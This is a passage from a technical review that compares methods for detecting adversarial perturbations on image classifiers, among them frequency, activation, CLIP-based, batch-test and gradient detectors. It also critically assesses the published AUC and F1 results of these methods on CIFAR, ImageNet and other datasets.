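Tramèr's theorem applies to every kind of detector, so it doesn't help a defender choose between them. That choice requires testing several detectors on the same images, network and attacks. Few published comparisons of this kind include a frequency detector, and those that do mostly compare it with network-reading detectors.

### Activation-based detectors

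Harder and colleagues compared their Fourier detectors with two popular detectors that use a network's internal activations. These two detectors treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point and measure where a new image's point lies relative to those of clean images.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many independent directions the surrounding points spread out in. Along a line, doubling the search radius takes in twice as many neighbours, while on a flat sheet it takes in four times as many. The estimate therefore depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If T₁ to T_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, from closest to furthest, a standard formula is

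LID = (k − 1) / Σ ln(T_k / Tⱼ)

where j runs from 1 to k − 1. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of about 1, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 4.7. An attack tends to push a point away from the clean ones, so even its nearest neighbours are all far off at similar distances, and its LID is high.

The Mahalanobis detector uses clean training images to find the average activations for each class and how much they normally vary. It then measures how far a new image's activations are from the nearest class average, in units of that variation. A shift of 0.5 therefore counts for much more in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 than in one with a standard deviation of 1. Before measuring each image, the detector alters it slightly, by an amount the user sets.

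The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, with the same attacked images for every detector.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, image only | 99.7% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| Fourier, magnitudes of feature maps | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Fourier, phases of feature maps | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| LID | 90.8% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.6% | 85.3% |
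| Mahalanobis | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

On FGSM, BIM and PGD, the image-only detector beats LID and comes within 1.5 points of Mahalanobis, although it has no access to the network. On DeepFool and C&W it is 24 to 29 points behind both.

The detectors rank differently on CIFAR-100. LID reaches an AUC of only 64.4% on DeepFool and 67.2% on C&W, not far above the image-only detector. Mahalanobis reaches about 95% on those two attacks but drops to 81% on BIM and 82% on PGD, well below the image-only detector's 94% and 95%.

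Small gaps in these results mean little, because Harder and colleagues tuned the detectors unequally. They set the size of the Mahalanobis detector's preliminary change to the image separately for each attack, which a defender couldn't do. For BIM, it was 0.00005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, 200 times larger. To help their own feature-map detectors with DeepFool and C&W on CIFAR-100, they switched to a single layer and a more flexible classifier.

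The image-only detector has its clearest advantage when it faces an attack it wasn't trained on. In the transfer tests that Harder and colleagues ran between FGSM, BIM and PGD, its AUC stayed above 97%, while LID's was 72% to 77% between FGSM and the other two. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 20.0% on FGSM after training on BIM, so it usually ranked attacked images as more normal than clean ones. One possible reason is that BIM's repeated steps push activations deep into the wrong class, where they look unusually typical, while FGSM's single step leaves them between classes. A detector that had learned to treat typical activations as suspicious would then rate FGSM images as more normal than clean ones.

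### Why the rivals failed on AutoAttack

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the comparison with the four attacks in AutoAttack, run separately at 8/255. They used logistic regression as the final classifier and reported F1 scores.

| Detector | PGD variant 1 | PGD variant 2 | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Fourier, image only | 94% | 91% | 60% | 64% |
| Fourier, feature maps | 96% | 93% | 55% | 75% |
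| LID | 53% | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| Mahalanobis | 49% | 49% | 46% | 48% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Fourier, image only | 82% | 77% | 60% | 78% |
| Fourier, feature maps | 97% | 96% | 52% | 92% |
| LID | 61% | 60% | 45% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis | 60% | 62% | 66% | 57% |

On a balanced test set, flagging images at random gives an F1 of 50%, and flagging every image gives 67%. By that standard, none of the detectors works on FAB, and LID and Mahalanobis don't work on any of the attacks.

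Lorenz and colleagues don't explain this collapse. It is surprising because the PGD variants work much like BIM, on which LID and Mahalanobis had AUCs of 93% and 99%. The attacks weren't weaker either, since 8/255 is slightly more than the earlier 0.03.

The switch from AUC to F1 can't explain the difference. In the earlier study, LID was 85.6% accurate on BIM and Mahalanobis was 97.3% accurate, which on a balanced test set guarantees F1 scores of at least 83% and 97%. The smaller sample is also an unlikely cause. The new comparison used 1,000 samples per dataset instead of about 8,000 pairs of images, but LID and Mahalanobis need few training examples because they produce only one number per layer. A shortage of examples should have hurt the Fourier detectors more, because they have thousands of inputs.

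The change of network may have affected the results. In the first study's VGG-16 network, the spectra of feature maps still revealed BIM in the last layers, with an AUC of 99%. In the wide residual network that Lorenz and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, the spectra gave an F1 of 93% to 96% for the first PGD variant in the early layers, but only 68% in the last layer. The attack's effect on the spectra seems to weaken with depth in that network, which would leave less for a detector that relies on later layers.

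The Mahalanobis detector can work well on a wide residual network, however. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested it on a network of this type against AutoAttack at 8/255, though with different images from those Lorenz and colleagues used. Its AUC was 99.2% when they tuned it for the attack and 81.6% when they didn't. On ResNet34, the figures were 85.1% and 29.3%. The detector's performance evidently depends heavily on its settings, so unsuitable settings probably explain much of its poor result in the tests by Lorenz and colleagues. Those tests are therefore good evidence that Fourier detectors can find AutoAttack's PGD variants at 8/255, but weak evidence that activation-based detectors can't.

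### Vision-language embeddings

Krakover and colleagues' detector, A4D, is image-only. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions to give a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A4D measures how similar an image's embedding is to those of ten phrases, such as "An image with high-frequency noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It standardises the ten similarities using 200 clean images and combines them into one score, with weights that follow the main direction in which they vary across those images.

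The comparison includes a simple relative of the frequency detectors, a noise estimate based on wavelets. The images came from TinyImageNet and a collection of street photographs, and every attack with a fixed ε used 8/255. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across four classifiers. (For AutoAttack, the Mahalanobis range covers only two.)

| Attack | A4D | Wavelet noise estimate | Mahalanobis, tuned for each attack |
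|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.8–99.6% | 94.1–99.6% | 61.5–96.5% |
| PGD | 95.4–99.7% | 87.3–97.4% | 61.9–99.9% |
| AutoAttack | 96.8–99.8% | 87.7–97.7% | 85.1–99.2% |
| BIM | 83.2–99.4% | 69.9–90.4% | 62.5–99.8% |
| Square Attack | 93.6–98.2% | 56.9–70.5% | 62.1–92.0% |
| C&W | 62.8–86.3% | 50.4–50.9% | 55.3–74.6% |
| DeepFool | 63.5–85.6% | 50.0–50.6% | 55.4–75.1% |

The wavelet estimate is about as good as CLIP on FGSM and not far behind on PGD and AutoAttack, so a single number for the noise in an image is apparently enough to detect many attacks at 8/255. The wavelet estimate does much worse on Square Attack, which changes whole squares of pixels by the same amount and so adds little fine detail except at their borders. It is no better than guessing on C&W and DeepFool, where CLIP does better but is still unreliable.

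Krakover and colleagues suggest that A4D struggles with C&W and DeepFool because their perturbations tend to follow the image's own edges. They applied Sobel filters to 200 images and to their perturbations, then measured how well the two edge maps matched. The match was closer for C&W and DeepFool than for the other attacks, whose perturbations looked more like random noise. This would also hide C&W and DeepFool from an edge-based detector, because noise along a strong outline barely changes the gradient energy. But these two attacks also make smaller changes, which alone could produce the same pattern. A test with their perturbations enlarged to match PGD's would help separate the two explanations.

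The paper calls A4D zero-shot, meaning that it needs no attacked images. It needs none to run, but Krakover and colleagues used attacked images in designing it, to choose how to combine the similarities and apparently to choose the phrases as well. The choice of phrases matters, since "A noisy image" hardly separated clean images from attacked ones. For one classifier, the results used to choose the combination rule match the final results to two decimal places on all seven attacks, so both sets of results probably came from the same images. The chosen rule had an average AUC about one point above the next-best rule and nine points above the worst.

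Grainy or heavily compressed photographs might also score high, because most of the phrases describe noise or tampering in general. The detector takes only about 9 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card.

### Changes in the prediction

Feature squeezing removes some of an image's detail and checks whether the network's output changes. It makes one copy with fewer brightness levels and another smoothed with a median filter, then compares the network's probabilities for each copy with those for the original. It flags the image as adversarial if the difference is large.

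Smoothing mostly removes high frequencies, so this method is related to frequency detection, but it measures how fine detail affects the network rather than how much there is. Smoothing away a perturbation too faint to stand out in the pixels can still change the network's output a lot. Reducing the number of brightness levels is less thorough than smoothing. Going from 256 levels to 32 erases about seven out of eight one-level changes but turns the rest into jumps of eight levels.

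Harder and colleagues, Lorenz and colleagues, and Krakover and colleagues didn't include feature squeezing, so their results don't show whether it beats a frequency detector. The median-filter test on deepfakes suggests feature squeezing could have the same trouble with JPEG compression.

### Statistical tests on batches

A statistical test checks whether a whole batch of images contains attacks. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and calculates how much the batch differs from it. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the test repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the difference. It flags the batch if the real difference exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

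Older tests of this kind mostly use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average features of the two sets. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that attacks often change the spread of a network's activations more than the average activation. USAD therefore compares how widely activations spread across images and how much they vary for a single image under small amounts of random noise.

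Against PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of 10 attacked images, while the MMD tests flagged between 29% and 75%. Batches that also contain clean images are harder to detect. With 50 images per batch, USAD flagged 90% of batches when 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were clean. Against an attack designed to evade it, USAD flagged 82% of batches of 10 and nearly all batches of 20. The main comparisons include no edge or frequency detector.

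USAD's detection rates aren't comparable with those of single-image detectors, because USAD pools images and pooling can strengthen a weak signal. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the image-only frequency detector of Lorenz and colleagues flagged 77% of attacked images and about 41% of clean ones. Suppose a defender collected 50 images and raised an alarm if that detector flagged at least 27 of them. If its errors on different images were independent, the alarm would be raised for almost every batch made up entirely of attacked images and for only about 4% of clean batches. Pooling can't help where there is almost no signal, as on ImageNet at 1/255, where the same detector does no better than guessing.

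Batch tests can also raise false alarms on images from unfamiliar cameras. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless difference from the reference set can trigger their test. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which images in the batch were attacked.

### Gradient-based detectors

Some detectors use the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how training on an image would adjust the network. Earlier versions measured the size of this gradient. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) instead estimates the dimension of a set of gradients from clean images, adds a new image's gradient and checks how much the estimate changes.

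Their detection rates are very high, even for small perturbations. The perturbation strengths in the table are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Attack | Strength in grey levels | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.0 | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| PGD | 2.6 | 100% | 95.3% |
| BIM | 7.7 | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| DeepFool | no fixed limit | 92.7% | 85.4% |
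| C&W | no fixed limit | 100% | 87.6% |

These rates come with many false alarms. Razmjoo and colleagues accept only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so the detector should wrongly flag about 20% of clean images.

A more serious problem is that the published algorithm takes the image's label as an input and defines the loss using the correct label. In the last layer, the gradient for that label's weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the label. If p is 99%, this factor is 0.01, and if an attack cuts p to 1%, it rises to 0.99. The gradient would therefore reveal that the network is wrong, but anyone who has the correct label could already catch every successful attack by comparing it with the network's prediction. Until someone repeats the test using the predicted label instead, the results don't show how well the method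 would work in practice.

The paper compares GradID with ten other methods, none of which is described as an edge or frequency detector. It cites a 2019 paper for their results, but most of the methods are newer, so the source of those figures is unclear.

### Learned patterns of activations

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed the GraphRectify detector to transfer from one classifier to another. It takes activations from four stages of a network and learns how they relate. Its training data include images attacked with PGD at 8/255. The final tests used only attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector, again at 8/255, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 images at 32 × 32 pixels.

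Across all the tests, GraphRectify's average AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a similar detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the new training data, the detector trained from scratch did better (78.9% against 76.4%). GraphRectify still made many errors at the default threshold, where its accuracy was 70.8%.

The results by attack suggest that a stronger attack could evade the detector more often. The AUC was 83.6% for FGSM, which takes one step, 87.4% for PGD with 20 steps, and 91.2% for a more elaborate version of PGD with 100 steps. More steps should make evasion easier, which would lower the AUC. But the attacks give equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and the extra steps may have mostly increased the classifier's confidence in a label that was already wrong. An attack that focused on the detector once the label had changed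 might lower these AUCs.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared GraphRectify only with variants of itself. They didn't test the high-frequency and edge detector they mention, so there is no direct evidence about which of the two detectors would do better.

### Human observers

People can also spot strong perturbations. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels and asked whether each had been altered. Participants spotted more than 80% of the images attacked at 8/255 and more than half of those at 4/255. They did poorly at 2/255 and missed nearly all the alterations at 1/255.

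The task was easier than it would be in ordinary use. The participants had seen examples of clean and attacked images and knew what to look for. Each saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked, so they could compare versions from memory. Someone who answered "altered" every time would have caught every attack, so the 80% can't be compared with a detector's AUC.

At a strength of 1/255, people in the study saw almost nothing, yet AutoAttack cut the accuracy of two undefended bird classifiers to below 0.2%. On photographs of this size, an attacker can therefore fool a classifier with changes that both people and image-only frequency detectors tend to miss.

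### Comparison by family

The table combines results from different test sets, so it describes the detector families without ranking them. "Attacked images" means examples of attacks used to train the detector.

| Family | Access needed | Attacked images needed | Running cost | Attacks handled | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge or noise score | Image only | No | Very low: one filter | Many FGSM and PGD attacks at 8/255 or more | Weak, smooth and minimal-distortion attacks |
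| Trained frequency detector | Image only | Yes | Very low: Fourier transform and small classifier | FGSM, BIM and PGD at about 8/255 | DeepFool, C&W and FAB; most ImageNet attacks at 2/255 or less, unless false alarms are very common |
| Fourier spectra of feature maps | Activations | Yes | Low to moderate: many transforms | The same, plus DeepFool and C&W on CIFAR-10 | FAB; many DeepFool and C&W attacks on ImageNet |
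| LID and Mahalanobis | Activations; Mahalanobis may also need gradients | Yes | Moderate: neighbour searches, or extra passes through the network | FGSM, BIM and PGD, and many DeepFool and C&W attacks, with suitable settings | AutoAttack in one comparison; unfamiliar attacks |
| Feature squeezing | Network's output | No | One extra pass per altered copy | Small perturbations that squeezing removes | Perturbations that survive squeezing |
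| Batch tests (USAD) | Activations | No | High: several noisy copies per image, plus reshuffling | Batches of mostly attacked images at 4/255 or more | Isolated attacks among clean images |
| Gradients (GradID) | Weight gradients and, as published, the correct label | No | High: a gradient and a new dimension estimate per image | All five attacks tested, but with the correct label supplied | Unknown without the correct label |
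| Vision-language embeddings (A4D) | Image only | Not for training, but for design | Moderate: one pass through CLIP | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack at 8/255 | Many C&W and DeepFool attacks |
| Learned activation patterns (GraphRectify) | Activations from two networks | Yes | High: passes through both networks | Many informed attacks at 8/255 | A substantial share of the same attacks |
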